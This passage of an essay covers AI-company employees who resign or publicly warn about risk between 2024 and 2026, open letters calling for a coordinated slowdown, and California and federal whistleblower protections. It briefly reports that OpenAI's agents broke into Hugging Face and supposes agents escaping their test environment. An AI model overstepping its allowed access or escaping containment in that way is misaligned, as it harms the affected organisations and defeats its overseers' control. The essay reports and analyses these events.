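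In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Most had worked at OpenAI. Two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom had also been at Anthropic. Six stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories asked companies to end agreements that forbid criticism about risks, support open criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

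OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline that sends complaints to the company is of limited use to someone complaining about its leaders.

### The departures of February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". His team had studied sycophancy and built defences against the use of AI in biological attacks. He was worried about AI and other global crises, and left to write poetry. Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning* summarises his complaint that people in fast-moving organisations find it hard to let their values govern what they do. The complaint was too general for Anthropic to fix or refute. Later that month the company dropped its promise to pause unsafe training,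 so his letter evidently did not make it more cautious about that decision.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation the same week in a New York Times essay against advertising in ChatGPT. She feared that the company would repeat Facebook's mistakes, with adverts based on what people confide to a chatbot. OpenAI had promised to label adverts and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. According to Memorandum's newsletter article *AI’s Safety Brain Drain*, OpenAI charged advertisers 60 dollars per thousand views during the test and expected to lose 14 billion dollars in 2026. Hitzig's objection was more specific than Sharma's, but she was asking OpenAI to give up revenue it badly wanted.

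The third case came from the product side. In January, OpenAI dismissed its vice president for product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about children's safety. Sayidali and colleagues note that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. The company said the two were unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

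The timing of her dismissal alone can't show who is right. A company that wanted to punish an objector would look for another reason to dismiss her, and an executive who had behaved badly might also have raised a valid objection a few weeks earlier. But whatever the reason for her dismissal, the case counts against the idea that product staff are hasty. Her job was to set rules for how people use a product, and she opposed a popular and probably profitable feature because of the people it might harm.

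### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, according to Fortune (2026).

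Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any specific misconduct. He told Axios (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would have to. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic did not immediately comment.

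Coxon left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, which a slowdown might have made less valuable, so he had a financial reason to keep quiet. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity. Ynetnews mentions unnamed people who suspected personal motives. Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

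Coxon's post reached over 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with about 1 million for Sharma's letter and 6.1 million for the statement in which Jan Leike accused OpenAI of putting products before safety. Leike, unlike Coxon, was complaining about something he had already seen. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference in views to timing. By September 2026 many Americans were already angry about data centres, and 77 percent of respondents in one survey worried that the centres would raise electricity prices. People are also more likely to believe and repeat a claim they keep hearing, whether or not it is true.

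Several researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate", and Evan Hubinger repeated his own high estimate of the risk of extinction. Hirschman found a similar effect when he returned to his theory in 1993 to explain the fall of East Germany. The flight of some citizens had encouraged others to protest at home.

Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Days later, Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* does not establish whether Coxon caused the delay or OpenAI had already planned it. Anthropic, which Coxon had left, went ahead with its own share sale in November.

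### Who remains after a resignation

Suppose a company has 100 employees and 40 of them are worried about its next model. If 20 of the worried employees resign, 20 of the remaining 80 are worried, so their share falls from 40 to 25 percent. The company has become less cautious even though nobody has changed their mind. If it then hires 20 people who are not worried, the share falls to 20 percent.

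The effect is larger in small groups, where companies make many of their decisions. The last column shows the probability that a random group of five contains nobody who is worried.

| | Staff | Worried | Share worried | Chance that none of five is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the resignations | 100 | 40 | 40% | 7% |
| After 20 resign | 80 | 20 | 25% | 23% |
| After the company replaces them | 100 | 20 | 20% | 32% |

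Hirschman described the same problem in schools. The parents who care most about quality, and who would complain most effectively, are the first to move their children elsewhere.

Public resignations can make up for the loss of worried staff if they change enough minds. To bring the share of worried staff back to 40 percent before any replacements arrive, 12 of the 60 who were not worried would have to become worried. A public resignation can also lead to outside pressure on the company, as happened at OpenAI over its exit terms. A quiet resignation leaves fewer worried staff at the company and creates no such pressure.

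The effect also depends on where people go. If the 20 join a rival that had the same mix of staff, that company will have 60 worried employees out of 120, or half. Leike and Coxon both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI before them. Moves like these may make one company more careful and its competitor less so. They also give the more careful company more skilled people, and if it uses them to build better models, the race may speed up.

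The numbers apply only if the 20 would have had some influence had they stayed. If managers never consult them, the company loses little caution when they go. A worried employee should therefore consider whether anyone acts on her advice and who would replace her, as well as how many people would notice her departure.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, gave staff a way to object without leaving. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and by the next day more than 1,200 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies had signed. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

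*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. If AI systems design their own successors, their capabilities could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Governments and companies might then want to buy time for security and oversight, but none wants to slow down alone, and they have no means of slowing down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown.

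The AI workers' letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted only the option of a pause. The letter does not specify what tools this would require. Experts Nolan consulted thought companies would need a neutral way to verify that rivals had slowed down, with the same rules for everyone. Some compared this to nuclear arms control.

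Many of the letter's signatories were executives, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and Amodei. Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram and had been Anthropic's chief product officer, also signed, so support was not confined to researchers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

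The signatures are harder to interpret because signing was far less risky than joining the 13 people in 2024. An Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, and some employees may have felt that their managers expected them to sign. The request also required nothing of the companies at the time, since it was addressed to the government. But staff and leaders of rival companies had put the same worry in writing, so each could see that the others shared it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, gave this as his reason for signing and wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

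Some of this has since happened. Zvi's *AI #188* reports that the White House accord with technology companies in September gave them permission to meet and agree on safety standards. Without that permission, competitors that agree to hold back products can get into trouble under antitrust law. The accord also called for evaluators who work inside the companies, and OpenAI announced its first such arrangement in November.

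That month OpenAI also published how the perplexity of its models had changed over time, and proposed that companies use this measure to pace development (Zvi reports the proposal in *AI #196*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If every company reported its models' perplexity on the same texts, outsiders could see how quickly the models were improving. But the measure covers only pre-training, and much recent progress has come from later stages, such as reinforcement learning. A company could keep to an agreed perplexity and still make its models far more capable.

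It is unclear how much of this the letter caused. The attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the same executives, and Coxon's post came before the accord. None of the measures is yet an international system that could slow anyone down. The letter's premise that no company wants to slow down alone was also too strong. Anthropic delayed its next training run without waiting for its rivals, although Amodei was still calling for legislation.

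### What the law protects

American law has no general protection for private-sector employees who report a danger. Most whistleblower laws cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. California already protected employees in any industry who reported that their employer was breaking the law, but not those who reported a danger that broke no law.

In September 2025 California adopted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees of the companies the act covers may now report breaches of it. For example, they can tell the authorities that a large developer has published false statements about catastrophic risks, ignored its own safety framework or failed to report a serious incident within 15 days. Before the act, staff who knew that a published safety claim was false had no clear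 protection if they said so.

A smaller group may also report dangers that break no law. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether this group includes only the safety team or also, say, everyone who works on information security. A pre-training researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

Even covered employees have this protection only for catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack that a person orders a model to carry out does not count, however large. Flattery, advertising and an "adult mode" don't count either,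 so the objections to them would have been protected only if they revealed a violation of the law.

To be protected, employees must also report to someone the act lists. The text on CounselStack names the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act. The list does not cover a post on X or an interview with a journalist. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who reported every month, and inform their directors every quarter. This is part of what the "Right to Warn" letter called for, but it leaves out the independent experts.

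SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from the bill's protections among the late changes. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a trivial amount for a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue. But an employee can sue for damages, and if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

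The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. Suppose an OpenAI employee had noticed beforehand that the agents could escape from their test environment, and had warned the government. The act covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but she would have needed reasonable cause to believe the harm might reach the threshold, and a break-in at one company might well have seemed too small to do so.

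A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover her more clearly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's because it sets no minimum number of deaths. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).
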